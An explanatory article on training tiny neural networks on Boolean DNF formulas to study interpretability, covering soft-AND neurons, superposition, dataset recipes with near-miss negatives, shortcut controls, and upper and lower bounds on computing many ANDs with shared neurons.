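# Small Boolean Tasks as a Test Bed for Interpreting Neural Networks

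## What the test bed is and the terms it needs

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that examines the parts of a trained neural network to explain how it computes its outputs. Some researchers in this field train very small networks on Boolean formulas, which are logical expressions whose variables are either true or false. They write a formula, generate inputs with the correct answer for each, train a network on those examples, and then search the learned numbers for traces of the formula. *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space* (Bebchuk and Shavit, 2026), for example, mostly uses networks with 16 or 32 neurons in the layer under study. Researchers study such networks, which have no practical use, because they already know what the network ought to compute.

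### The missing answer key

Nobody has that knowledge for a large network. Researchers describe what a network computes in terms of *features*, which are properties of the input that the network represents internally, such as "is written in French" or "mentions a dog". Nobody has a complete list of any language model's features. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) cites Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet, in which researchers identified about twelve million features and thought it quite likely that the full number was orders of magnitude larger.

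Researchers have no list of a network's features, so they estimate the features and test the estimates indirectly. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses the first network's activity as a combination of a few directions, each a candidate feature. One test measures how well a description in words predicts when a candidate is active. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey, reports that sparse autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several such tests. A high score therefore does not establish that the network uses the candidate features.

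The word "feature" has no settled definition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three in *Toy Models of Superposition*: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, and any property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. They wrote with the third in mind but chose not to commit to it.

A researcher who writes the formula can stipulate that its variables and parts are the features. The formula determines which inputs should give True and which False, and it suggests natural intermediate steps, but a network could in principle reach the right answers another way. Researchers therefore still have to find out whether the trained network computes the formula part by part.

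*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (Kodama, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates what the key makes possible. Kodama and colleagues trained small networks on formulas, then used standard "unlearning" methods to try to erase one part of the formula while keeping the rest. One method, gradient ascent, runs training in reverse on the examples to be forgotten. Afterward, the weights for the targeted part still pointed in almost exactly their original direction (a cosine distance of at most 0.002, where 1 would mean perpendicular). A median of 7 epochs of retraining on that part brought its detection rate back to 80 percent. Gradient ascent had suppressed the knowledge without removing it, and Kodama and colleagues could see this because they knew which weights to compare.

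### The formula and its features

Most of the formulas in this line of work are in *disjunctive normal form*, or DNF. A DNF formula is an OR of several *clauses*, and each clause is an AND of variables or negated variables. A clause is true when everything in it is true, and the formula is true when at least one clause is. A very small example has two clauses:

(x1 AND x2) OR (x3 AND x4)

The variables x1 to x4 are the *input features*, which the network receives directly, as 1 for true and 0 for false. The clauses are the *computed features*. The network never receives the value of (x1 AND x2), so if it produces that value, it must do so from x1 and x2. Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, likewise count each clause as one feature, and Kodama and colleagues use each clause to represent one concept in a language model.

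### How a neuron computes an AND

An artificial neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a number, the *weight* of that input, and adds up the results. It then adds another number, the *bias*, which does not depend on the input. Finally, it applies a fixed function to the total. In these networks that function is the *ReLU* (rectified linear unit), ReLU(t) = max(0, t), which leaves a positive total unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. A negative bias therefore sets a threshold that the weighted sum must exceed for the neuron's output to be above zero.

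One such neuron can compute the AND of two variables exactly. If both variables have a weight of 1 and the bias is −1, the neuron computes ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1). The sum inside the ReLU is 1 when both variables are on, 0 when one is on, and −1 when neither is on. The ReLU turns the −1 into 0.

Training starts from random weights and biases and adjusts them step by step to reduce the error on the examples. The neuron ends up computing ReLU(x1 + x2 − b), where b is learned rather than set to 1 by hand. This function is a *soft AND*. The table shows the exact version next to two soft ones.

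| x1 | x2 | x1 AND x2 | ReLU with b = 1 | ReLU with b = 0.6 | ReLU with b = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.4 | 0.6 |

With b = 0.6, the neuron outputs 0.4 when only one input is on and 1.4 when both are, a difference the next layer can easily separate with its own threshold. With b = 1.4, the neuron outputs zero when only one input is on, but its output when both are on is weaker. At this higher threshold, even if a third variable reached the neuron with a weight of 0.4, x1 and that variable together would still produce no output. The learned weights are also rarely exactly 1. The neuron is a soft AND because its output is clearly positive only when both inputs are on.

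Longer clauses need a higher threshold. For a clause of k variables with weights of 1, the exact AND has b = k − 1, so a clause of four variables needs b = 3. (Bebchuk and Shavit give b = 1 as the exact value for a four-variable clause. That is a slip, since with b = 1 any two of the four variables would already produce an output of 1.)

### A network with three hidden neurons

A *hidden layer* is a row of neurons between the inputs and the output. All the neurons in it receive the same inputs, each with its own weights and bias. The output unit then multiplies each neuron's value by an *output weight*, adds the products and a bias of its own, and the network's answer is True if the total is positive. A positive output weight makes the neuron count as evidence for True, a negative one as evidence for False. In the notation that Kong and colleagues use, the whole calculation is

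z = W2 · ReLU(W1 x + b1) + b2

where x is the list of inputs, W1 holds the first-layer weights with one row per neuron and one column per input, W2 holds the output weights, and b1 and b2 are the biases.

The following weights, chosen by hand for illustration, solve the two-clause formula with three hidden neurons. The output bias is −1.5.

| | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 | Bias | Output weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
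| Neuron 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Neuron 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Neuron 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

Neuron 1 is the exact AND for the first clause and neuron 2 the exact AND for the second. Neuron 3 has weights on all four variables and is positive whenever at least two of them are on, whichever two they are. A few inputs show how the parts combine:

| Inputs that are on | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Total at the output | Answer |
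|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.5 | False |
| x1, x2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | True |
| x3, x4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | True |
| x1, x3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | False |
| x1, x2, x3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1.5 | True |

The network is right on all sixteen possible inputs. Someone with only the weights could work backwards to the formula. The columns for x1 and x2 are identical, as are those for x3 and x4, but the two pairs differ, which shows that each pair forms a clause. Reading a trained network works on a similar principle, but the numbers are much less tidy.

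### Polysemantic neurons, interference and superposition

Neuron 3 is *polysemantic*, meaning that it takes part in computing several unrelated features, here both clauses. Its output alone is not enough to determine which clause is true, or whether either is. When x1 and x3 are on, neither clause is true, but neuron 3 has the same value as when x1 and x2 are on.

That unwanted signal is *interference*. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, isolate it by splitting the sum inside a shared neuron into two parts. For the first clause, the sum inside neuron 3 is (x1 + x2 − 1) + (x3 + x4). The first bracket is the clause's AND, and the second is interference from variables outside the clause. No bias removes the problem, because x1 and x3 have the same weights as x1 and x2. The example network still gets the answer right because each clause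 also has a second neuron. A true clause switches on two neurons, the false pair (x1, x3) switches on only one, and the output bias of −1.5 separates the two cases.

Sharing neurons between features reduces accuracy, and networks usually do it because they have too few neurons to give each feature its own. *Superposition* means representing more features than there are neurons. In the simplest case, a network represents two features with one number. Suppose that number is the first feature minus the second. It is positive if only the first is on and negative if only the second is, but if both are on they cancel, as if neither were on. When features are *sparse*, meaning that each is rarely on, they are hardly ever on together. One ReLU applied to the number and another applied to its negative then recover both features almost perfectly. In such a case, Shi and colleagues find that as the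 features become sparser, the share of each feature's variance that a ReLU readout explains approaches 100 percent, while the best readout without a ReLU reaches 50 percent. With n neurons, only n directions can be at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles can grow exponentially with n, as Elhage and colleagues note.

*Computation in superposition* requires a layer to compute, not just store, more new features than it has neurons. A layer of 8 neurons would qualify if it correctly computed 16 clauses. The three-neuron example does not qualify because it computes only two clauses, although one of its neurons is polysemantic. Polysemanticity and superposition are distinct in general, as the post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains in detail. Researchers observe polysemanticity in single neurons, and superposition is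 one possible cause of it.

Researchers disagree about how much of what happens inside large networks superposition explains. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the best-known polysemantic neurons in an early image model. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the neurons of language models form as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders do. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) report from companion work that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. This work affects how typical of large networks we should consider the small ones. In a small network, a researcher can count the features and neurons and see directly whether features share neurons.

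### Where the approach came from

Elhage and colleagues made toy models a standard tool for these questions in 2022. Their main models dealt with storing features rather than computing new ones. In one, a network compressed five features into two numbers and then reconstructed them. When the features were often on, the network learned to give the two most important features a direction each and drop the other three. When each feature was off 90 percent of the time, it kept all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon. They also showed that a small network could compute absolute values in superposition.

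Two theoretical papers studied computation in superposition in 2024. Hänni and colleagues objected that earlier models of superposition either involved almost no computation or left some of it outside superposition. They studied a layer that must compute the AND of every pair of its inputs. With one neuron per pair, 100 inputs would need 4,950 neurons, but they proved that a layer with shared neurons can use far fewer if few inputs are on at once. Adler and Shavit proved a limit on such savings. For a broad class of Boolean tasks, the number of neurons must grow at least roughly as the square root of the number of features computed, whereas the number needed only to store the features can grow as the logarithm.

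A proof that suitable weights exist does not show that training will find them. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (April 2025) studied whether it does in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*. They trained small networks normally on Boolean formulas, sorted the learned weights into positive, negative and near zero, and looked for patterns shared by the inputs of each clause. This method, which they call combinatorial interpretability, needs only the finished weights. It doesn't require a record of the network's activity or a second network to interpret the first. In an article for the software company Red Hat, where Alistarh and Shavit also work, the three compared earlier methods to a list of a cake's ingredients and their own goal to finding the recipe. The ICLR conference lists the work for 2026 as *Toy Models of Combinatorial Interpretability*.

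Adler and colleagues found that training does produce such patterns, and later work has focused on three questions. The first is which hidden neurons are used for which clause, and how the output is correct even though the clauses interfere. The second is how the learned weights relate to the features, which is easy to see when each input is one variable and much harder when an earlier layer has already mixed the variables. The third is how far the findings apply to networks that weren't trained on a formula.

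## Choosing the formula and the inputs

The researcher's choices of formula and inputs both affect the trained weights. Poorly chosen inputs can let a network reach high accuracy without computing any clause.

### The formula

A pattern in the weights is stronger evidence when clauses are longer, because it is less likely to arise by chance. If the sign of each weight were decided by a coin flip, a neuron would have positive weights on both variables of a two-variable clause one time in four, and on all the variables of a four-variable clause one time in sixteen. In a network with 16 neurons and eight clauses, chance would produce about 32 such matches if the clauses had two variables and 8 if they had four. Adler and colleagues use both lengths.

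The next choice is whether clauses may share variables. A formula is *read-once* if each variable occurs in it exactly once. Kong and colleagues use only read-once formulas without negations, so that clauses do not interfere through a shared variable. If clauses do share variables, the number of clauses can also differ from the number of features the network computes. For example, x1 occurs twice in (x1 AND x2) OR (x1 AND x3), and the single neuron ReLU(2x1 + x2 + x3 − 2) is positive exactly when this formula is true. The formula has two clauses, but the neuron computes x1 AND (x2 OR x3) as one feature and does not compute either clause separately.

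No single neuron can compute the read-once formula (x1 AND x2) OR (x3 AND x4). The sums of weights w1 + w2 and w3 + w4 would both have to exceed the threshold, while w1 + w3 and w2 + w4 stayed at or below it. That is impossible, because the first two sums and the last two have the same total.

A drawback of read-once formulas is that every new clause adds new variables, so the number of inputs grows with the number of features. In one series of experiments, Kong and colleagues go from 3 clauses to 32, which takes them from 12 variables to 128. If clauses can share variables, the number of inputs can stay fixed. For example, with 32 variables and 64 clauses of four variables each, each variable occurs in eight clauses on average.

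When inputs are sparse, a negated condition is usually true, so it gives the network little information. If 5 of 32 variables are on, for example, NOT x7 is true 84 percent of the time. Adler and colleagues study negated variables separately.

The ratio of clauses to neurons determines how much the clauses have to share neurons. In a network with 16 neurons, each of 8 clauses could have two neurons to itself, but if the network computes 64 clauses, some neurons must be used for more than one. Kong and colleagues vary the ratio by adding clauses or removing neurons.

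Finally, the network can have one output or several. A network with a separate output for each clause has to tell the clauses apart, while a network with a single output only has to compute the OR of them all. Adler and colleagues also try several outputs, but the main recipes use one.

### Three published recipes

The table compares two recipes from Adler and colleagues, here called "pairs" and "random clauses", with the read-once recipe from Kong and colleagues.

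| | Pairs | Random clauses | Read-once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input variables | 16 | 32 | 4 per clause |
| Hidden neurons | 16 | 16, 32 or 64 | Varied, often 8 |
| Clauses | 8 pairs | 2 to 64 clauses of four | Varied, all of four |
| Examples | 30,000 | 20,000 | Any chosen number |
| Variables on | 2 to 6 | 4 to 6 in both classes | A quarter to three eighths of all variables in True examples |
| False examples | Balanced against True ones | Three of a clause's four variables on | Half near misses, half random |
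| Input values | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 to 0.5 for off, 3 to 3.5 for on |

None of the recipes draws inputs uniformly from all possible combinations. Uniform sampling switches on half the variables on average. If the eight pairs share no variables, it also makes the formula true 90 percent of the time, so a network could score 90 percent by always answering True. With eight separate clauses of four variables, uniform sampling makes the formula true 40 percent of the time, but the inputs are still far from sparse.

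For example, a read-once formula could have 16 variables in four clauses: x1 to x4, x5 to x8, x9 to x12 and x13 to x16. To make an input, the generator picks a clause at random and a number of variables to switch on, in this case between four and six.

For a True example, suppose it picks the second clause and the number five. It switches on x5, x6, x7 and x8, plus one random variable from outside the clause, say x11.

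A *near miss* is a False example that narrowly fails to satisfy a clause. Suppose the procedure picks the second clause again and chooses to switch on six variables. It switches on x5 to x8 and two others, say x11 and x14. Then it switches off one variable of the chosen clause, say x7, and checks that no other clause is true.

| | x1–x4 | x5–x8 | x9–x12 | x13–x16 | Variables on | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
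| True example | 0000 | 1111 | 0010 | 0000 | 5 | True |
| Near miss | 0000 | 1101 | 0010 | 0100 | 5 | False |

The two examples have the same number of variables on, but that is partly luck. Because the generator removes a variable from each near miss, near misses have three to five variables on and True examples four to six. A rule that only counts variables could still classify about two thirds of an equal mixture correctly. (In their prose, Kong and colleagues describe flipping one variable in every clause. Their pseudocode removes one variable from the chosen clause only, as here.)

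The last step is to replace each 1 with a random value between 3 and 3.5 and each 0 with one between 0 and 0.5. Kong and colleagues add this variation to make training more stable and to encourage generalization. It also changes the thresholds to expect when reading the weights. For a neuron with weights of 1 on the four variables of a clause, a true clause gives a sum of at least 12, and a clause with one false variable gives at most 11. The threshold therefore has to lie between 11 and 12, instead of between 3 and 4 as with plain zeros and ones. For clauses of six variables, both limits would be 18, leaving no gap for the threshold.

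### Why near misses matter

Suppose a simpler generator switches on two random variables in every example, and in True examples it also switches on all four variables of some clause. Every True example then has at least four variables on, and every False example has two. A neuron with equal weights on all the variables can solve this task by counting how many are on, whatever the clauses are.

Giving both classes the same number of on variables removes that shortcut but leaves a subtler one. For example, with eight separate clauses of four variables each, drawn from 32 variables, and five variables on in each input, only about 6 percent of random False inputs have three variables of the same clause on. A network that answered True whenever at least three variables of a clause were on would be right on every True example and about 94 percent of the False ones. It would score about 97 percent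 on a balanced set without learning the AND of all four variables.

Near misses are the inputs on which that rule fails. If all the False examples are near misses, as in the random-clause recipe, the rule scores 50 percent on a balanced set. In the read-once recipe it scores at most 75 percent. But a network trained with only near misses as False examples never trains on ordinary False inputs, such as five scattered variables, so its answers on them depend on how it happens to generalize. Kong and colleagues' mixture includes both kinds of False input.

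A small formula also allows some shortcuts even when the False examples are near misses. Suppose the random-clause recipe produces two clauses with no variable in common, so that only eight of the 32 variables matter. The rule "True if at least four of those eight are on" ignores how the eight variables divide into clauses. It is still right on every True example and, if totals of four, five and six on variables are equally common, on about 73 percent of the near misses. Its accuracy on a balanced set is then about 87 percent. The rule's advantage shrinks as added clauses use more of the variables. High accuracy on a formula with few clauses is therefore weak evidence that the network has learned the clauses.

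### Class balance

The share of True examples affects the weights as well as the baseline score. A hidden neuron is called a *positive witness* or a *negative witness* according to the sign of its output weight. Adler and colleagues found that the share of positive witnesses rises with the share of True examples. When 90 percent of the examples were True, few negative witnesses remained.

They also report that the input distribution affects how often each pattern of positive and negative weights occurs quite a bit. These counts depend on both the formula and the sampling, so comparing them between two papers makes sense only if the sampling is similar. A researcher who trained on eight separate pairs with uniform inputs would get 90 percent True examples without choosing that balance, and might mistake the shortage of negative witnesses for a property of ANDs.

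### What the label requires

Even when the researcher knows the formula, many different computations can produce the same True/False labels. The formula (x1 AND x2) OR (x3 AND x4), for example, is equivalent to

(x1 OR x3) AND (x1 OR x4) AND (x2 OR x3) AND (x2 OR x4)

A network could compute these four ORs without computing either original clause and still be right on every input. Size rules out some alternatives to the written formula, but not all of them. For eight separate clauses of four, the same rewriting produces 65,536 ORs, far too many for a network with 16 neurons to compute one by one.

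Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, show how large this ambiguity can be. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. The network was small enough for them to list every candidate explanation. They found many subnetworks that computed XOR perfectly on their own, and several valid logical readings of a single subnetwork. They also tested two candidate algorithms by changing internal values and checking whether the output changed as each algorithm predicted. Both passed perfectly, each at more than one place in the network. XOR of two inputs constrains a network much less than a formula with eight clauses does, so the ambiguity may be smaller in the networks discussed here. Still, the result shows that perfect accuracy alone is not enough to infer the mechanism.

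Bronstein, Brutzkus and Globerson (2022) also found evidence that training favors the written clauses. In *On the inductive bias of neural networks for learning read-once DNFs*, they trained networks on read-once formulas with uniform inputs. The neurons ended up aligned with the clauses, even though many other networks would have had zero training error. They proved that an idealized form of training, with infinitely small steps, cannot converge to solutions that memorize the training examples. They also proved that the networks aligned with the clauses are exactly those that fit the examples with the smallest possible weights.

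These results are for *convex* networks, whose output is a convex function of the input. A network with one hidden layer is convex if all its output weights are non-negative. The ordinary networks that Adler and colleagues train can also have negative witnesses, so the proofs do not automatically apply to them. On another task, however, Adler and colleagues could tell from the weight patterns which feature was present in an input, although they had trained the network only on a yes/no label.

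In *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization*, Ghoukasian and Kratsios (2026) cite growing evidence that conventionally trained networks can fit their data or exploit statistical shortcuts without recovering the underlying rule. Their algorithm instead first infers a circuit of AND, OR and XOR gates from the examples, then converts it exactly into a ReLU network. They therefore know which group of neurons computes each gate, a guarantee that conventional training does not offer. In their tests, these networks were more accurate than conventionally trained ones in several settings with little data, and less accurate in others.

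### Controls

Four controls guard against the problems described above:

- **Random weights.** Search for the same patterns in a network with random weights, as Adler and colleagues do. Only the excess over this baseline is evidence of learning.
- **Several seeds.** Repeat the experiment with new starting weights and new examples, and with new formulas if the clauses are random. Adler and colleagues use ten random formulas per setting. All read-once formulas of a given size without negations are the same apart from the names of the variables, so new ones add nothing. Kong and colleagues instead repeat the training, usually ten times.
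- **Held-out inputs.** Set aside particular combinations of variables, because a fresh random sample may not be new. Only 14,876 combinations of 16 variables have two to six on, fewer than the 30,000 examples in the pairs recipe. With 16 variables it is also easy to test all 65,536 combinations, which gives the error over the whole truth table that Ghoukasian and Kratsios use. Report errors on dense inputs separately if training used only sparse ones. If the test set also serves to choose the best model, as in the pseudocode of Kong and colleagues, a third set is necessary for an unbiased score.
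- **Shortcut rules.** Measure how well simple rules do on the same examples: always giving the more common answer, counting the on variables, a weighted count with one threshold, and "three out of four". A network that does no better than the best of them has given no evidence that it computes the clauses.

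## A hand-built network that computes many ANDs with shared neurons

Before looking for a computation in trained weights, it helps to know what a correct one could look like. Adler and Shavit constructed a network that computes many ANDs of two variables with far fewer neurons than ANDs. Adler and colleagues later explained the idea with a simplified version that anyone can write down by hand:

1. For each clause, choose a small random set of neurons. This set is the clause's *code*.
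2. Give both inputs of the clause a weight of 1 on every neuron in the code, and 0 on the others.
3. Give every neuron a bias of −1, so that each neuron in the code computes the AND.
4. In the next layer, read the clause by averaging the neurons in its code.

### Three clauses and a false alarm

The paper's example has the clauses (x3 AND x6), (x2 AND x4) and (x7 AND x9). The first clause's code is neurons 4 and 10, and the other two codes share neuron 2. For the arithmetic here, we assume that the code for (x2 AND x4) also includes neuron 8 and the code for (x7 AND x9) also includes neuron 1.

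| | x3 | x6 | x2 | x4 | x7 | x9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neuron 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neuron 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Neuron 8 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Neuron 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

When x3 and x6 are on, neurons 4 and 10 both output 1, so the readout for their clause is 1. No other clause uses those neurons. The two clauses that share neuron 2 interfere with each other:

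| Inputs that are on | Neuron 2 | Neuron 8 | Neuron 1 | Readout for x2 AND x4 | Readout for x7 AND x9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x2, x4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| x2, x7 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x2, x4, x7 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 1 |

In the second row neither clause is true but both readouts are 0.5, so a threshold of 0.75 would still give the right answers. In the third row no threshold works, because the readout for the false clause (x7 AND x9) is 1, the same as for a true clause with nothing else on. If each code had four neurons and the two codes still shared only one, the shared neuron would contribute less to each readout, and the false readouts would be 0.5 in the last row and 0.25 in the others.

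Computing the OR of the three clauses is easier than computing each clause separately. If all five neurons have an output weight of 0.5 and the output bias is −0.75, the total is positive exactly when at least one clause is true. In the third row, the false alarm for (x7 AND x9) doesn't make the OR wrong, because (x2 AND x4) is true.

Longer codes also share more neurons by chance, so they may not help. The next table is for 100 neurons and 200 clauses with no variables in common, which gives 19,900 pairs of clauses. If two codes share more than half of their neurons, one active input from each clause pushes both readouts above 0.5.

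| Neurons per code | Chance that two random codes share more than half | Expected number of such pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 199 |
| 3 | 0.18% | 36 |
| 5 | 0.06% | 12 |
| 9 | 0.018% | 4 |

The benefit has a limit. With nine neurons per code, each neuron belongs to 18 codes on average, so it has weights from 36 inputs. If several inputs are on at once, many neurons will be active even though none of the ANDs they help compute is true. Adler and Shavit use codes whose length grows only as the logarithm of the number of clauses. Since the codes are random, a particular draw can fail, but the designer can test every pair of active inputs and draw again if necessary.

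### Inputs that occur in several clauses

An input that occurs in several clauses has a weight of 1 on every neuron in those clauses' codes. Adler and Shavit define the *feature influence* of an input as the number of outputs it can affect. An input can affect an output if flipping it changes that output for at least one setting of the other inputs. For ANDs, this is the number of clauses that contain the input. Every input of a read-once formula has an influence of 1.

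High influence causes accidental overlap. Let m' be the number of clauses and n the number of neurons, and suppose two inputs each occur in t clauses but never in the same one. If each clause's code has about log m' neurons, each input has a weight of 1 on about t log m' neurons. By chance, the two inputs share about (t log m')²/n neurons. Adler and Shavit use about √m' · log m' neurons, so the overlap is about t² log m'/√m'. When t reaches m'^(1/4), the overlap is about log m', as large as a whole code. Beyond that, two inputs that share no clause activate more neurons together than a true clause should.

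Adler and Shavit therefore call an input *light* if its influence is at most m'^(1/4) and *heavy* if its influence is greater. With 10,000 clauses, the threshold is 10. They use the codes described so far only for clauses with two light inputs.

For clauses with two heavy inputs, the construction uses a random set of neurons for each input instead of for each clause. Every neuron is in an input's set with probability m'^(−1/4), so two inputs share about n/√m' neurons, which is again about log m'. These shared neurons are the clause's code. This works because there are few heavy inputs. The m' clauses have only 2m' places for inputs, so fewer than 2m'^(3/4) inputs can occur more than m'^(1/4) times each. With 10,000 clauses, there are fewer than 2,000 heavy inputs.

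Clauses with one light and one heavy input need a third method. It includes a neuron that switches off these clauses' readouts whenever two inputs with influence above √m' are on together, because such a pair would otherwise activate a large share of the neurons.

With 64 clauses, the random-clause recipe reaches an average influence of 8, well above the threshold of 64^(1/4), or about 2.8. But Adler and Shavit derived that threshold for very large numbers of two-variable clauses, so it does not predict where a network with 16 neurons will fail.

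### The upper bound

The simplified version has a separate input for each variable and a separate readout for each clause. In Adler and Shavit's full construction, the inputs, neurons and outputs are all in superposition, so one layer can pass its results to the next using at most n numbers.

A layer receives n numbers, each the sum of a random subset of the input variables. The layer then works in four steps:

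1. It estimates each variable by averaging the numbers to which that variable contributes. The estimate is exactly 1 or more for an active variable and close to 0 for the others.
2. It applies the weights for the codes, the bias of −1 and the ReLU.
3. It averages over each clause's code, which gives one readout per clause.
4. It mixes the readouts into n new numbers, in the same way as the inputs, and rounds these to remove the remaining noise.

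If carried out separately, steps 1 and 3 would require one number per variable and one per clause, which would defeat the purpose. Since averaging and mixing are both linear, the designer can multiply the matrices of neighbouring steps in advance, so the finished network contains only n-by-n matrices. The codes are no longer visible in its weights, because the weights are products of the original matrices. The same difficulty comes up later for trained networks with an embedding matrix.

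The noise determines how wide the network must be. For clauses with light inputs, the noise in each of the n new numbers is on the order of m' log² m'/n², so doubling the number of neurons cuts it to a quarter. Once n is a large enough multiple of √m' · log m', the noise stays below a small constant and the rounding removes it. Errors then do not accumulate, and a designer can stack as many of these layers as needed.

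The basic proof allows at most two active inputs. According to Shi and colleagues, allowing k active inputs multiplies the number of neurons needed by a factor on the order of k · 2^k · log m, where m is the number of inputs. The recipes with 0/1 inputs in the previous section switch on at most six inputs, and for k = 6, k · 2^k is already 384. The construction therefore saves neurons only when few inputs are on and the number of clauses is very large.

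### The lower bound

In the February 2026 revision of their paper, Adler and Shavit show that computing m' ANDs requires at least on the order of √(m' log m') neurons. Their construction exceeds this bound by a factor of only √(log m'), so no design can do much better.

The proof works by counting functions. A network that computes the ANDs of m' different pairs of inputs can list the results in any of m'! orders. Each order is a different function, so an architecture that can compute all of them needs at least m'! parameter settings. P bits of parameters allow at most 2^P settings, so P must be at least log2(m'!), which is on the order of m' log m'.

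For 1,000 ANDs, log2(1000!) is about 8,530 bits. A network with n neurons per layer has n² weights in each matrix. If it had a single matrix with 8 bits per weight, n² would have to be at least 1,067, so it would need at least 33 neurons per layer. In general, with a fixed number of layers and a fixed number of bits per weight, n² must grow at least as fast as m' log m', so n must grow at least as fast as √(m' log m').

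Allowing mistakes does not change the result much. Adler and Shavit use m' test inputs, each of which makes exactly one of the ANDs true, because a network that always output zeros would usually be right on a random pair of active inputs. They then select a large group of orders that differ from one another on many of the test inputs. As with error-correcting codes, a network that is wrong on a fixed fraction of the test inputs, less than half, still gives answers closer to the intended function than to any other in the group.

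The bound is somewhat weaker if the order of the outputs does not matter, because the network then only has to distinguish different sets of ANDs. For some choices of m and m', this removes the logarithm from the bound.

The bound also implies that n neurons can compute at most about n²/log n features. Ignoring constant factors, 1,000 neurons could compute at most about 100,000 features, far fewer than they can store. Adler and Shavit conclude that the number of parameters is a good estimate of how many features a network can compute.

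Shi and colleagues point out that the bound applies to an architecture that must be able to compute every function in a large family. A single function can have a much smaller implementation. The smallest experiments are also far from the bound. There are 2,027,025 ways to divide 16 variables into eight pairs, so 21 bits are enough to specify the formula in the pairs recipe. A network with 16 inputs and 16 hidden neurons has 256 first-layer weights, each with many bits, so the counting bound does not explain any sharing of neurons between clauses in such a network.

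The cost comes from sharing neurons between ANDs, because storage remains cheap even when a next layer has to compute from it. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, study a random stored code from which a separate unit reads each of the possible ANDs. Each unit adds the signals of its two features and compares the sum with a threshold. Without interference, the sum is 2 if both features are on and 1 if one is. Li and colleagues calculate how many numbers the stored code needs when k of m features are on. For small k, the answer is a constant times k log m:

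| Requirement | Threshold of 1.5 | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The expected number of wrong outputs approaches 0 | 16 k log m | 4 k log m |
| The chance that all outputs are right approaches 1 | 8 k log m | 2 k log m |

The best threshold is close to 2 instead of halfway between 1 and 2. When few features are on, far more pairs have one active feature than two, so there are many more chances for a false alarm than for a miss. The first requirement is stricter because one unusually noisy feature can spoil many of its ANDs at once, and these rare clusters of errors raise the average.

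### Random codes for all pairs

Hänni and colleagues use a design close to the one for heavy inputs. Their task includes every pair of the m inputs, so there is no point in assigning neurons to selected clauses. Each input connects with a weight of 1 to a sparse random set of neurons, and every neuron has a bias of −1. The readout for a pair averages the outputs of the neurons that both inputs connect to.

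Suppose the layer has 1,000 neurons and each input has a weight on a random tenth of them. Any two inputs share about ten neurons, and a third input has a weight on about one of those ten. If x1 and x3 are on and x2 is off, the readout for (x1 AND x2) is about 0.1 instead of 0. With 100 inputs, this layer has a readout for each of the 4,950 pairs. Some sets of three inputs will overlap much more by chance, and Hänni and colleagues choose a width large enough to make such overlaps negligible.

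The paper requires every readout to be within a small error ε of the correct 0 or 1, not just that some threshold separates true from false. It proves that if the gap between true and false readouts can be arbitrarily small, there may be no ReLU layer after which a threshold can tell whether the AND of two such features is true.

The necessary width depends on how the inputs arrive:

- **Separate inputs.** The width grows only as a power of log m, namely log⁸ m/ε². Shi and colleagues calculate that log⁸ m is about 25 billion for a million inputs. If we take the formula literally with ε = 0.1, it gives 2.5 trillion neurons, five times as many as one neuron per pair. The theorem describes growth for enormous m and is no guide to the size of a practical network.
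- **Inputs in superposition.** The width grows roughly as √m/ε², ignoring logarithms. (The abstract gives m^(2/3) for this case, but the theorem itself gives √m.)
- **Many layers.** A network that imitates a Boolean circuit with m gates in each layer needs a width of about m^(2/3), ignoring logarithms and a factor for the number of active features. After each layer of ANDs comes another that corrects errors, because small errors could otherwise grow exponentially with depth. The result covers all but a negligible fraction of the permitted inputs.

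Hänni and colleagues need only about √m neurons to compute the ANDs of all pairs of m inputs. There are about m²/2 such ANDs, and Adler and Shavit's lower bound would require at least about m neurons for that many. Shi and colleagues explain that the tasks differ. "All pairs" is a single fixed function, so the parameters do not have to distinguish it from any other, and the counting argument behind the bound does not apply. Each pair's readout also needs its own weights, which the neuron count leaves out. For many layers of chosen gates, where the tasks are more alike, Adler and Shavit's construction is narrower. With a million gates per layer, and ignoring logarithms, its width is about 1,000, compared with about 10,000 for Hänni and colleagues' construction.

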